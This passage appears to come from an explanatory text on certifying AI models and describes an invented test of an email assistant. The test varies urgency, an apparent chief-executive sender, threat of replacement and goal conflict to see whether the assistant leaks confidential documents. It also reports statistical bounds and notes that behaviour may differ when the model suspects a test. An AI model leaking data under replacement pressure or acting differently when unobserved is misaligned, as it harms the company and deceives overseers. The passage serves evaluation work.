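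A certificate for the email assistant could follow the same principle. In this invented example, evaluators randomly draw 320 requests sent by one company's staff in the spring and edit each to involve a confidential document. They vary five features: whether the recipient is entitled to the document, whether the request is urgent, whether it seems to come from the chief executive, whether the assistant faces replacement, and whether its goals conflict with the company's. Each of the 32 combinations gets ten requests, and the assistant handles each request once. It sends the document in all 160 cases where it should and in none of the other 160.

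| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | one version, with fixed weights, settings and instructions |
| Features varied | entitlement, urgency, apparent sender, threat of replacement, goal conflict |
| Features held fixed | English, a single exchange, email as the only tool, no memory of earlier requests |
| Population sampled | one company's spring requests, edited so that all 32 combinations are equally common |
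| Ability shown | sending the right document when asked |
| Dependence shown | whether it sends the document depends on entitlement |
| Leak rate when the recipient is not entitled (95% upper bounds) | 1.9% overall; 7.2% for urgent requests that seem to come from the chief executive; 26% for any single combination |
| Claims withheld | that it never leaks; that it would behave the same with other languages, tools or longer exchanges; that later versions are safe; that it behaves the same when it has no reason to suspect a test |

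Because some recipients are entitled to the information, the assistant has to vary its behaviour to pass. An assistant that never sent anything would have leaked nothing, but it would have failed half of the scenarios.

The overall bound of 1.9% holds only if the combinations are equally common. In ordinary use, most requests probably involve no urgency, no chief executive, no threat and no conflict, but only ten of the 160 scenarios with an unentitled recipient matched that description. The bound for those requests is therefore 26%, even though they are presumably the easiest. Lowering it to 1% would take a separate random sample of 299 such requests with no leaks. Each bound also has its own 5% chance of error, so for the bounds on all 16 combinations without entitlement to hold together with 95% confidence, each would have to rise to 44%.
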